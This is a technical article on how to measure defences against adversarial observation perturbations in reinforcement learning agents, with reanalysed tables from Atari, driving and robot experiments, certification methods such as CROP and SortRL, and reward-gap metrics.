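| | Defended action is the clean one | Defended action is the attacked one | Defended action is neither |
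|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | reversed (*R*) | surviving (*S*) | diverted (*D*) |
| Attack failed | kept (*K*) | same as kept | broken (*B*) |

Over *N* steps, the two scores are

$$\text{reversed-attack rate} = \frac{R}{R+S+D}, \qquad A_1 = \frac{R+K}{N}$$

Suppose an attack succeeds on 7 of 10 steps. The defence restores the clean action on 2 of those 7 and keeps it on the 3 steps where the attack failed. The agent takes the clean action on 5 of 10 steps, so agreement is 50%, but the reversed-attack rate is 2/7, or 29%. Without the defence, agreement would have been 30%.

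Subtracting the undefended agreement from the defended one shows what the defence contributed:

$$\frac{R+K}{N} - \frac{K+B}{N} = \frac{R-B}{N}$$

The gain in agreement is the number of attacks the defence reversed minus the number of intact actions it changed, divided by the number of steps. The reversed-attack rate does not count the changed intact actions. If the defence in the example had also replaced all 3 intact actions, its reversed-attack rate would still be 29%, but agreement would drop to 20%, which is lower than with no defence.

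A defence can also lower performance when there is little attack damage to reverse. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defended a simulated robot arm whose network turns camera pictures and written instructions into movements. As a control, a plain grey square was put in the picture instead of an attack. With the defence off, the robot completed 67.92% of its attempts, about the same as with no square (68.75%). With the defence on, it completed 59.17%. A reversed-attack rate would not have captured this loss, because the square had done almost no damage for the defence to reverse.

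### Which attacks to count

A rate computed over all attacked steps counts failed attacks as successes for the defence. If an attack succeeds on 66% of steps, a defence that does nothing still scores 34%, because the original action was never changed on the other steps.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict the next frame of an Atari game from earlier frames and the agent's moves. The policy computes action probabilities for both the predicted frame and the frame the agent received. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the detector reports an attack and the agent acts on the predicted frame. When scoring the detector, the researchers counted only alterations that changed the agent's action, because including failed attempts could make the detector look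 unreasonably good.

A defence of this kind reverses a successful attack only if it detects the alteration and the predicted frame then leads to the clean action. Its reversed-attack rate is therefore the share of successful attacks it detects multiplied by the share of those detected attacks for which the predicted frame gives the clean action. If it detects 90% of successful attacks and the predicted frame gives the clean action in 80% of those cases, it reverses 72%. Lin and colleagues measured detection but judged the replacement actions only by the agent's reward.

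Counting only successful attacks makes defences harder to compare, because each may face a different set. Suppose an attacker changes an ordinary agent's action on 700 of 1,000 steps, and a cleaning defence reverses 350 of these changes. The reversed-attack rate is 50%, and 350 wrong actions remain. If the attacker succeeds on only 200 of 1,000 steps against an agent trained to be more stable, and the same defence reverses 40, the rate falls to 20% but only 160 wrong actions remain. The attacks that still work on the stable agent may be the hardest to undo. Reports of a reversed-attack rate should therefore include the attack's success rate.

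### The BARReL experiment

Bykovets and colleagues published action-level results for their attention defence on the Atari games Breakout, MsPacman and SpaceInvaders. They started with a standard network of three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the picture, and trained it with proximal policy optimisation, a common method for policies that output action probabilities. Between the first and second layers they inserted a *Bottleneck Attention Module*, which added 1,993 weights to about 2.2 million. Because the input is a stack of four frames, the module can also learn which moments matter.

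Ordinary training produced attention maps that were generally unsuitable for cleaning, so the team trained the agent under a PGD attack with ε = 0.1. They attacked only every tenth frame because attacking every frame might have stopped the agent from learning. This light adversarial training gave the agent little protection by itself, but it produced usable maps.

When the agent plays, the defence multiplies the first layer's activations by these maps. The maps have very high contrast between important and unimportant regions, so the multiplication nearly deletes the unimportant ones.

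In this experiment, the clean action is the one the same adversarially trained network picks on the unaltered frame with the cleaning step off. The results therefore measure whether cleaning restored that network's decision. They do not compare that decision with the choice of an ordinary agent that never had the attention module.

Bykovets and colleagues report four measures:

- *% Successful Attacks* is how often PGD changes the agent's most probable action.
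- *Reversed-TOP-1* is the percentage of "fully reversed" attacks, where the defended action matches the clean one.
- *Reversed-TOP-2* is the percentage of "partially reversed" attacks, where the defended action matches the first or second choice on the unaltered frame.
- *Reversed-ANY* is also a percentage of "partially reversed" attacks. Here the defended action only has to differ from the attacked one, or the original action must already have had the highest probability.

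The figures are averages over ten games per setting, without error ranges, against an attacker who did not know about the cleaning step.

| Game | ε | % Successful Attacks | Reversed-TOP-1 | Reversed-TOP-2 | Reversed-ANY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.01 | 66.22 | 57.78 | 89.53 | 65.01 |
| Breakout | 0.05 | 93.42 | 35.51 | 76.59 | 49.75 |
| Breakout | 0.1 | 95.76 | 32.73 | 66.36 | 51.41 |
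| Breakout | 0.5 | 84.54 | 15.45 | 66.10 | 15.45 |
| MsPacman | 0.01 | 74.0 | 30.73 | 50.62 | 83.25 |
| MsPacman | 0.05 | 100.0 | 22.44 | 44.15 | 70.39 |
| MsPacman | 0.1 | 100.0 | 19.74 | 34.627 | 70.54 |
| MsPacman | 0.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.35 |
| SpaceInvaders | 0.01 | 94.0 | 13.67 | 40.15 | 41.24 |
| SpaceInvaders | 0.05 | 100.0 | 2.6 | 17.77 | 35.59 |
| SpaceInvaders | 0.1 | 100.0 | 0.045 | 7.2 | 31.25 |
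| SpaceInvaders | 0.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The cleaning step restored the original action most often in Breakout and hardly ever in SpaceInvaders. It restored fewer actions as the budget grew. With the defence on, reward under attack was higher than the best undefended result in all three games, but still far below clean reward.

Two entries look odd. The 0.045 for SpaceInvaders could be a percentage, equal to one frame in about 2,200, which ten short games could produce. It could also be an unconverted fraction, meaning 4.5%. That would be higher than the 2.6% at half the budget, but nothing else in the table rules it out. Attacks on Breakout also succeeded less often at ε = 0.5 than at ε = 0.1, even though an attacker with the larger budget can make every alteration that the smaller one allows. Either PGD missed alterations that would have worked, or the games passed through different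 states.

### What the percentages are percentages of

Despite its name, "Reversed-TOP-1" does not appear to be a share of successful attacks, because the numbers suggest a different denominator. The 57.78% reported for Breakout at ε = 0.01 is therefore probably not the share of successful attacks that the defence undid. Conclusions drawn from the different denominator, including this one, are inferences that do not appear in the paper.

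The Breakout results at ε = 0.5 suggest that the reversed rates are shares of all frames, not of successful attacks. Attacks succeeded on 84.54% of frames and failed on 15.46%, which matches the Reversed-TOP-1 rate of 15.45% apart from rounding. The match would be a coincidence if the denominator were successful attacks, but if it is all frames, the rates match because the agent kept its original action where the attack failed and the defence reversed nothing. Reversed-ANY is also 15.45%, which fits this reading because it means the defended action never differed from the attacked one on frames where the attack succeeded.

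The wording also supports this reading. Bykovets and colleagues write that in MsPacman the original action returned for about 30% "of states", not of attacks. The second half of their definition of Reversed-ANY covers cases where the original action already has the highest probability, which only makes sense if the count includes failed attacks.

If Reversed-TOP-1 is measured over all frames, it is the top-1 agreement when the defence is on, and 100% minus the attack success rate is the agreement when it is off. In Breakout at ε = 0.01, agreement rose from 33.78% to 57.78%, a gain of 24.00 points. This gain is the share of frames where the defence reversed a successful attack, minus the share where it changed a decision that the attack had left intact. The defence therefore reversed attacks on at least 24.00% of frames. Attacks succeeded on 66.22% of frames, so it reversed at least 36% of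 successful attacks.

Reversed-ANY gives an upper limit on the share of successful attacks that the defence reversed. It counts every frame on which the attack failed or the defence moved the agent off the attacked action, which is 65.01% of frames. Subtracting the 33.78% on which the attack failed leaves 31.23%, which includes all the reversed attacks. Attacks succeeded on 66.22% of frames, so the defence reversed at most 47% of successful attacks.

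The same calculation applies to the other settings where some attacks failed. If Reversed-TOP-1 is smaller than the limit from Reversed-ANY, Reversed-TOP-1 is the upper end of the range.

| Game | ε | Agreement, defence off | Agreement, defence on | Reversed-attack rate (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.01 | 33.78% | 57.78% | 36–47% |
| Breakout | 0.05 | 6.58% | 35.51% | 31–38% |
| Breakout | 0.1 | 4.24% | 32.73% | 30–34% |
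| Breakout | 0.5 | 15.46% | 15.45% | 0% |
| MsPacman | 0.01 | 26.0% | 30.73% | 6–42% |
| SpaceInvaders | 0.01 | 6.0% | 13.67% | 8–15% |

On Breakout, the defence's contribution to agreement grew from 24.0 points at ε = 0.01 to 28.9 points at ε = 0.05. The published figures make the defence look much weaker at the larger budget because they fell from 57.78% to 35.51%, but most of that fall occurred because the attack failed less often.

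The opposite problem appears in MsPacman, where the gain was only 4.7 points at ε = 0.01, compared with 22.4 at ε = 0.05. The defence is unlikely to be worse at reversing the weaker attack. If it reversed at least the same 22.4% of successful attacks, it must also have changed at least 11.9 of the 26 percentage points of decisions that the attack had left intact, or nearly half of them. That is possible, because the multiplication changes what the later layers receive whether or not the attack worked. The paper has no results for the cleaning step on unaltered frames, which would help to check this.

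In the six settings where every attack succeeded, the two denominators are the same, so the rates can be read directly. Reversed-attack rates can be compared with those of a defence that ignores the screen and picks actions at random. MsPacman has nine actions, so random picks would reverse 11% of successful attacks, about half the share that the cleaning step reversed at ε = 0.05 and 0.1. SpaceInvaders has six, so random picks would reverse about 17%, far more than the 2.6% that cleaning reversed at ε = 0.05. Breakout has four, so random picks would reverse 25%, not far below the 30–34% inferred for ε = 0.1. Random picks in Breakout would also change three quarters of the decisions that the attack had left alone, and Lin and colleagues found that agents choosing random actions whenever they detected an attack did not keep competitive rewards. A low reversed-attack rate may therefore be no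 better than guessing, even when the defence looks helpful compared with an undefended agent.

### When "partly reversed" includes the attacker's own action

Reversed-TOP-2 can count an attack as partly reversed even when the defence leaves the attacked action in place. In Breakout at ε = 0.5, Reversed-TOP-2 is 66.10% but Reversed-ANY is only 15.45%. The 50.65-point difference can only come from frames where the attack succeeded, the defence left the attacked action in place, and that action was the agent's second choice on the unaltered frame.

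If the rates are shares of all frames, about half of all frames count as partly reversed even though the agent still takes the action the attacker caused. These frames make up 77% of the Reversed-TOP-2 total. If the rates are shares of successful attacks instead, the same is true of about half of those attacks, so the problem arises under either reading.

Since the cleaning step changed no actions in this setting, an agent with no defence would also have scored 66.10%. Of the successful attacks, 60% pushed the agent to its second choice, compared with the 33% expected if the new action were random among the other three.

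A likely reason is that the second choice needs the smallest change in scores to become the first. PGD only pushes the agent away from its preferred action and doesn't target a particular replacement. In the invented Breakout example, the clean scores were RIGHT 5.2, NOOP 4.6, FIRE 4.5 and LEFT 4.1. Lowering the score for RIGHT alone by 0.7 makes the agent choose NOOP. To make it choose LEFT, the attacker also has to raise the score for LEFT or lower the scores for both NOOP and FIRE.

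At the three smaller budgets in Breakout, the same subtraction gives at least 24.5, 26.8 and 15.0 points. In MsPacman at ε = 0.5 it gives 5.3. In SpaceInvaders at that budget, the defended action was among the agent's top two on 0.24% of frames, so the attack almost never led to the second choice. A very large alteration may push the network so far from its normal behaviour that its ranking on the clean frame no longer predicts which action it chooses. In the remaining settings Reversed-ANY is larger than Reversed-TOP-2, and the subtraction gives no information about how often the attacker's action counted as a partial success.

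A better definition of a partly reversed attack would require the defended action to be the clean second choice and to differ from the attacked action. The evaluator could then see how often the defence itself moved the agent to its second choice.

### Diverted attacks

Reversed-ANY has a different weakness, because it counts any action except the attacker's as a reversal. Every attack succeeded in MsPacman at ε = 0.05, so the published figures give an exact split. The defence restored the original action in 22.4% of attacks, led to a third action in 48.0% and left the attacker's action in place in 29.6%. In SpaceInvaders at the same budget, the shares were 2.6%, 33.0% and 64.4%. In both games, the defence's cleaning step led to a third action more often than it recovered the original one.

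The third action in a diverted attack could be a sensible alternative or worse than the one the attacker caused. Choosing actions at random would move an MsPacman agent off the attacked action 89% of the time, compared with 70.39% for the cleaning step, so a high Reversed-ANY on its own is weak evidence for a defence.

Research on image purifiers outside reinforcement learning suggests why diversion might be common. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to small changes across an image and finds that they rarely restore the original response. More often they smooth or redirect the change. If a defence for a game-playing agent does the same, the policy receives a picture that matches neither the clean frame nor the attacked one, and it may well choose a different action from the one it would choose for either. The maps do not involve actions,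 so they can only make this explanation plausible.

### Restoration rates in later work

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report a "recovery" figure that measures regained task success or reward, not the share of successful attacks reversed. Zhu and colleagues report an attack recovery of 76.97% for their robot defence, which is the share of lost task success that the defence regained. Their robot policy builds each movement from a fixed vocabulary of action tokens, so they could have counted how many tokens returned to their original values. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, also defines defence recovery using total reward per episode.

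Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, clean a driving agent's observations in three ways and average the results. One method adds random noise, another uses a network that learned to reconstruct normal observations, and the third keeps only the main patterns of variation in the data. The agent chooses among five actions, such as changing lane or slowing down, so it would have been easy to count how often the defence restored the original action, but the study reports only rewards and collisions. Averaging did much better than any single method on both measures, but neither shows whether the agent returned to its original manoeuvres or found other safe ones.

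*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) addresses backdoors, harmful behaviours that an attacker plants in an agent and later sets off with a trigger. The method gives each step a suspicion score, and a triggered step scored higher than a normal one about 86% of the time on average. This figure measures detection, and a reversed-attack rate would also require a replacement action for each suspicious step.

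Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the closest match in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. Their *deviation rate* is the percentage of steps on which the agent's action on the altered observation differs from its action on the true one. They measured it in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, for an agent protected by DP-DQN. That defence, from Sun and Zheng's *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), combines a cautious policy with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from an image in many small steps.

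| Attack on the defended agent | Deviation rate | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| PGD, ε = 15/255 | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| Screen rotated by 1 degree | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| SHIFT-O (realistic false picture that follows the true history) | 22.8% | 77.2% |
| SHIFT-I (realistic but imaginary sequence of pictures) | 51.4% | 48.6% |

These figures are not comparable with those of Bykovets and colleagues for the pixel-by-pixel attack, although they are far better. The games, policies and budgets differ, and the reference here is the cautious agent's own action on the true picture. The table therefore measures how stable a retrained policy is, not whether the defence restores the original decision of an ordinary DQN.

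A deviation rate measured with the defence on also does not show how many attacks the defence reversed. For PGD at ε = 15/255, the rate was 3.2%. If the diffusion model caused none of these deviations itself, the share it reversed depends on how many of the cautious policy's actions the attack changed with the diffusion model off. If the attack changed 80%, the model reversed 96% of successful attacks. If it changed only 4%, the model reversed 20%, and nearly all of the 96.8% agreement would have occurred without the model. Sun and colleagues' comparison of attacks does not include the deviation rate with the diffusion model off, so readers cannot use it to distinguish between these cases.

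## Proving that an action cannot change

Agreement scores and deviation rates cover only the alterations an attacker tried. If PGD fails to change an action, a different attack with the same perturbation budget might still succeed. A *certificate* is a proof that no alteration within the budget can change the action. The proof does not cover alterations outside the budget, such as rotating the screen.

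### Bounding every action's score

To certify an action, an evaluator works out how low its score can fall and how high every other score can rise. Suppose that, over all observations within ε of the true one, action A scores between 4.1 and 5.0 and action B scores between 3.0 and 4.0. A's lowest score is above B's highest, so the agent always picks A. If B could reach 4.3, the ranges would overlap and this test could not certify A, even though B might never outscore A on the same observation.

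*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the basic method for finding these ranges, which passes them through the network one layer at a time. A weighted sum is lowest when each input with a positive weight is at the low end of its range and each input with a negative weight is at the high end. Most of these networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An entirely positive range stays the same, an entirely negative one becomes zero, and one that straddles zero now starts at zero.

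A tiny network shows why overlapping ranges prove so little. It has two pixels, *p* and *q*, both at 0.5, and the attacker may change each by 0.1. One hidden unit computes *p* + *q*, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The other computes *p* − *q*, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2, or between 0 and 0.2 after the ReLU. The scores are

$$Q_A = 2h_1 - h_2, \qquad Q_B = 2h_1 - 0.5$$

where *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> are the two units' outputs. The computed range is 1.4 to 2.4 for A and 1.1 to 1.9 for B, so they overlap. But A can never score 1.4. That would require both pixels to be dark, to make *h*<sub>1</sub> small, and *p* to be bright, to make *h*<sub>2</sub> large. A's true minimum is 1.6. Even the true ranges overlap, because A is lowest when both pixels are dark and B is highest when both are bright. A's lead over B is 0.5 − *h*<sub>2</sub>, which never falls below 0.3, so the action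 cannot change.

Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by bounding the difference between two scores directly. For each rival action *a*, they compute a number *u*<sub>a</sub> that satisfies

$$u_a(s) \;\ge\; \max_{\hat{s} \,\in\, B(s)} \left[\,Q(\hat{s}, a) - Q(\hat{s}, a^*)\,\right]$$

where *a*\* is the clean action and *B*(*s*) is the set of observations within the budget. If *u*<sub>a</sub> is below zero for every rival, the action has a certificate. The remaining looseness comes from the ReLUs, whose bent shape the method replaces with a simpler region that surrounds it. Tighter versions cost more. Zhang and colleagues used one that takes a few times as long as running the network normally, while the tightest known at the time were orders of magnitude slower.

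### The action certification rate

The *action certification rate* is the share of steps at which the evaluator can prove that no alteration within the budget changes the action:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{a \neq a_t^{\text{clean}}} u_a(s_t) < 0\right]$$

On a given set of states, the certification rate is a lower limit on the policy's top-1 agreement with itself under any attack within the budget. Agreement measured under PGD is an upper limit on the worst case, because a stronger attack could reduce agreement further. If the certification rate is 60% and agreement under PGD is 95%, the worst-case agreement is between 60% and 95%.

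The reference policy is the certified policy itself, so for a retrained agent the rate does not measure agreement with the original policy. Certifying a cleaning defence would require bounding the denoiser and the policy together, because the attacker's alteration passes through both.

### Full reward with no proof

Zhang and colleagues published certification rates for four Atari games in 2020. They allowed the attacker to change each pixel by 1/255 of the range from black to white and averaged the results over 50 episodes. Their own training penalty, which favours a stable top action, came in two versions. One used PGD to search for the worst alteration during training, and the other used computed bounds.

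Each cell below gives clean reward, reward under a PGD attack and the certification rate. The first row is an agent with no defence. The other rows are agents defended by their training, so the defence is always on. The RoadRunner figures for the undefended agent come from a later test by Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*.

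| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 / 0% | 34.0 / 0.0 / 0% | 1,308 / 56 / 0% | 43,390 / 0 / 0% |
| Adversarial training on half the frames | 10.1 / −21.0 / 0% | 25.4 / 0.0 / 0% | 1,126 / 9 / 0% | 22,944 / 14 / 0% |
| Robust imitation learning | 19.7 / 18.1 / not given | 32.9 / 32.5 / not given | 239 / 191 / not given | 12,107 / 5,753 / not given |
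| Stability penalty with PGD | 21.0 / 21.0 / 0% | 33.9 / 23.7 / 0% | 1,245 / 1,006 / 0% | 34,032 / 20,402 / 0% |
| Stability penalty with bounds | 21.0 / 21.0 / 100% | 30.0 / 30.0 / 100% | 1,235 / 1,232 / 98.4% | 44,638 / 44,732 / 47.5% |

The imitation-learning agents faced a weaker attack of four PGD steps instead of ten.

A low certification rate means that the proof is missing, and the agent may or may not be vulnerable. On Pong, the rate was 0% for both the agent trained with PGD, which won every point under attack, and the undefended agent, which lost every point. On RoadRunner, the agent trained with bounds had certificates for fewer than half of its actions, yet the attack did not lower its average reward.

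A high certification rate doesn't show that an agent plays well. An agent that always chose the same action would have a rate of 100%. On Freeway, the fully certified agent earned 30.0, compared with 34.0 for an undefended agent that was not under attack.

The two versions of the penalty have such different rates because they minimise different quantities. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, point out that PGD finds one bad alteration, which gives a lower limit on the worst case, while computed bounds give an upper limit. Training on the upper limit lowers the same kind of quantity that must be below zero for a certificate. Training on PGD's alterations can make the agent stable and still leave the bounds too loose to prove it. Their own method shows the same difference on RoadRunner. The agent trained with PGD earned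 49,700 with no attack and 43,286 under attack, with a rate of 0%, while the agent trained with bounds earned 49,500 and 48,230, with a rate of 94.7%.

### Building the proof into the network

Nie and colleagues changed the network instead of the penalty. In their method, SortRL, every unit sorts its inputs by size and takes a weighted average with fixed weights. As a result, if no pixel changes by more than ε, no action's score can change by more than ε. An attacker can at worst lower the top score by ε and raise the second-highest by ε, so a lead of at least 2ε certifies the action. For ε = 1/255, the lead must be at least about 0.008. The evaluator can calculate the lead from the network's normal output, without computing bounds separately.

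The SortRL agent learns by imitating an ordinary agent's actions on 100,000 recorded states, with a second training term that widens the lead of the top action. Nie and colleagues compared its certification rates at 1/255 with those of the bounds-trained agent of Zhang and colleagues (SA-DQN) and two later methods, RADIAL and WocaR:

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
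| SA-DQN | 100% | 100% | 97.63% | 60.20% |
| RADIAL-DQN | 89.49% | 99.82% | 98.17% | 99.42% |
| WocaR-DQN | 59.05% | 99.90% | 96.75% | 98.41% |
| SortRL-DQN | 100% | 99.94% | 99.69% | 99.98% |

SortRL's rates are above 99.6% in every game.

The same training method can have different rates in different papers. SA-DQN's rate on RoadRunner was 47.5% in 2020, 60.2% in Nie and colleagues' table and 81.9% in Li and colleagues' table. Li and colleagues retrained the agent, which probably explains some of the difference. A tighter or looser method of computing bounds would also change the rate, even for the same agent, so comparisons are safest within a single table.

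A certificate for one budget does not apply to a larger one. In Pong, SA-DQN had a certification rate of 100% at 1/255, but it scored −19.75 under PGD when Nie and colleagues raised the budget to 5/255. RADIAL-DQN had a lower certification rate at 1/255 and still scored a perfect 21.0 at 5/255.

### Certificates from random noise

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify actions without following ranges through the network. They add random noise to the observation many times, average the resulting scores for each action, and let the agent take the action with the highest average. Averaging makes the scores change slowly as the observation changes, which limits what an attacker can achieve. If *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> are the averaged scores of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the action cannot change within a radius of

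$$r_t = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right)$$

Here σ is the spread of the noise and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.1, *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.7 and *q*<sub>2</sub> = 0.5, the radius is about 0.026.

This radius limits the total change to the picture, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 picture by 1/255 gives a total of 0.33, more than ten times the radius in the example. A CROP radius therefore cannot be compared directly with a certification rate at 1/255 per pixel.

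CROP gives every step its own radius instead of a yes or no at one budget. The certification rate at budget *r* is the share of steps with a radius of at least *r*, which Wu and colleagues call the *certified ratio*. Of the nine training methods they tested, RADIAL had the largest radii on Freeway, and SA-DQN trained with bounds had the largest on Pong. The radii on Pong rose and fell regularly as the ball travelled back and forth. An average over the episode therefore hides that the same agent was much easier to certify at some moments than at others.

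More noise makes the scores smoother but brings them closer together, and it can ruin the agent's play. Freeway agents tolerated σ up to 1.0, while suitable values for Pong were between 0.01 and 0.03. The certificate holds only with high probability, because the averages come from a limited number of noise samples.

Most importantly, the certificate applies to the agent that averages over noise, not to the network underneath. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), a study of agents that plan routes around one another, this kind of smoothing cut the success rate without an attack to about 65%. The researchers therefore deployed the unsmoothed agents, which had no guarantee, and used the certificate only to check how smooth the trained policies were.

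### From certified actions to certified reward

If every action in an episode has a certificate, the attacker cannot change any of them, and reward under attack equals clean reward. Zhang and colleagues proved this for the Pong games they tested. A game with a different random start would need its own proof.

A few uncertified steps are enough to make the calculation very hard, because at each one the evaluator has to try every action the attacker might cause and play on from there. With *n* uncertified states and *m* possible actions at each, this requires *m<sup>n</sup>* trajectories, since each uncertified state multiplies the number by *m*. Twenty states with three actions each give 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion trajectories. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly write the count as *n<sup>m</sup>*, which would give only 8,000. The changed actions also lead to new states, some of which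 may lack certificates too.

CROP makes this search smaller by also computing, at each step, a radius within which only the top two actions are possible, another for the top three, and so on. If only two actions are possible at each of the twenty states, the count falls to about a million. The search starts with a budget of zero and raises it to the next value at which a new action becomes possible. It then plays out the new branches and records the lowest total reward. The search works only in games without randomness. For some agents, the resulting bound equalled the reward under PGD over a wide range of budgets, so no stronger attack could have lowered their reward further. On Pong, the search gave useful bounds only for small budgets.

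CROP's other approach avoids the search by adding noise to every observation in the episode and recording the total reward over many episodes. If the attacker may change each of *H* observations by up to ε, the *p*-th percentile of reward under attack is at least the *p*′-th percentile without an attack, where

$$p' = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}\right)$$

With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and 100 steps, the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the rewards without an attack. With 400 steps, the guarantee drops to the 2nd percentile. Longer episodes therefore get weaker guarantees, even if the agent is no easier to attack at any one step.

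More recent work has focused on improving these reward guarantees. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained agents so that the top action had a larger lead over the others under noise. These agents had a certified average reward up to twice that of agents trained with noise alone. The gain was largest in CartPole and smaller on Atari games. Each certification used 10,000 games, and the attacker had a single budget for the whole episode rather than a new one at each step.

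*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, September 2026) extended reward certificates to a score that also penalises variation between episodes. Training agents to avoid risk generally raised the certified bound, but the bound fell once the agents became too cautious. The proof assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation, on the grounds that the effects carry through the rest of the episode. This attacker is much weaker than the one in the Atari experiments, who alters every frame.

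### Limits on continuous actions

For a continuous action such as a steering angle, a proof that it stays exactly the same is out of reach. Zhang and colleagues instead compute an upper limit on how far the action can move:

$$U_s \;\ge\; \max_{\hat{s} \,\in\, B(s)} \left\lVert \pi(\hat{s}) - \pi(s) \right\rVert$$

A proven limit of two degrees, for example, would mean that no alteration within the budget can turn the wheel more than two degrees from the clean action. On five simulated control tasks, their training made these limits a few times smaller than those of ordinary agents. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) makes the same division for agents that average over noise, giving a radius for discrete actions but only an "action bound" for continuous ones.

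An evaluator could calculate a certification rate from such a limit by choosing a tolerance and counting the steps at which the limit stays within it. A guarantee on reward would also require knowing how the environment responds to every action inside the limit. Zhang and colleagues consider that too difficult except in the simplest tasks, such as balancing a pendulum.

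## The gap to clean reward

When no proof is available, an evaluator can measure how much an attack reduces reward by running the agent for whole episodes and adding up the reward. A full comparison needs four averages: clean reward and reward under attack, each with the defence off and on. Some published results leave out one of the four, and the same defence can look excellent or poor depending on how the evaluator combines the others.

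### Three ways to report the same result

The *absolute gap* is the reward still missing when the agent plays under attack with the defence on:

$$G = R^{\text{clean}}_{\text{off}} - R^{\text{attack}}_{\text{on}}$$

The superscript shows whether an attacker is active, and the subscript shows whether the defence is on. The *share of clean reward kept* uses the same two averages as a ratio:

$$K = \frac{R^{\text{attack}}_{\text{on}}}{R^{\text{clean}}_{\text{off}}}$$

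The *recovered fraction* compares what the defence won back with what the attack took:

$$F = \frac{R^{\text{attack}}_{\text{on}} - R^{\text{attack}}_{\text{off}}}{R^{\text{clean}}_{\text{off}} - R^{\text{attack}}_{\text{off}}}$$

*ARB4WM* uses this formula for defence recovery. A value of 0 means the defence made no difference, 1 means the agent earns its full clean reward again, and a negative value means the defence reduced the attacked agent's reward further. Some defences in that benchmark scored below zero, including adding random noise to the picture.

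Mohan and colleagues published three of the four averages for their driving agent, which they attacked with FGSM. Their defence cleans each observation in three ways and averages the results.

| Task | Clean reward, defence off | Reward under attack, defence off | Reward under attack, defence on | Absolute gap | Share kept | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 30.63 | 5.87 | 18.38 | 12.25 | 60% | 51% |
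| Merging | 11.93 | 2.90 | 11.49 | 0.44 | 96% | 95% |

The highway result is reported both as an increase of over 213% and as a recovery of more than 60% of the original performance. Both figures are correct, but the 60% is the share of original performance that the defended agent kept under attack, and the undefended agent already kept 19%. The defence therefore recovered about half of the performance lost to the attack. The percentage increase is the least informative of these numbers because it has no fixed upper limit. An agent that goes from 1 point to 3 has improved by 200%, even if its clean reward is 100.

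The recovered fraction also has a weakness, because its zero point moves with the attack. Suppose a defended agent earns 60 points under each of two attacks and its clean reward is 100. If the first attack cuts the undefended agent's score to 20, the recovered fraction is 50%. If the second cuts it only to 50, the fraction is 20%, although the defended agent plays equally well in both cases. Atari researchers usually rescale scores between two fixed points instead, which don't move when the attacker gets stronger. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes this scale, on which an agent playing at random scores 0 and an average human scores 1.

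### What the defence costs and what the attack still costs

The absolute gap has two parts:

$$G = \left(R^{\text{clean}}_{\text{off}} - R^{\text{clean}}_{\text{on}}\right) + \left(R^{\text{clean}}_{\text{on}} - R^{\text{attack}}_{\text{on}}\right)$$

The first bracket is the reward lost by using the defence when there is no attack. The second is the reward the attack still removes when the defence is on. Separating the two requires measuring clean reward both with and without the defence.

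*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) measured all four averages. Its attacks include *universal perturbations*, each a single alteration that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every frame. The table shows one of these attacks on Freeway, against the frame-prediction defence of Lin and colleagues and the stability training of Zhang and colleagues. The undefended agent's clean reward was 34.0. Under attack, it earned 0.5 at ε = 0.01 and nothing at ε = 0.05.

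| Defence | ε | Clean reward, defence on | Reward under attack, defence on | Cost of the defence | Remaining cost of the attack | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame prediction | 0.01 | 32.0 | 20.9 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 61% |
| Stability training | 0.01 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 88% |
| Frame prediction | 0.05 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 32.0 | 0% |
| Stability training | 0.05 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 62% |

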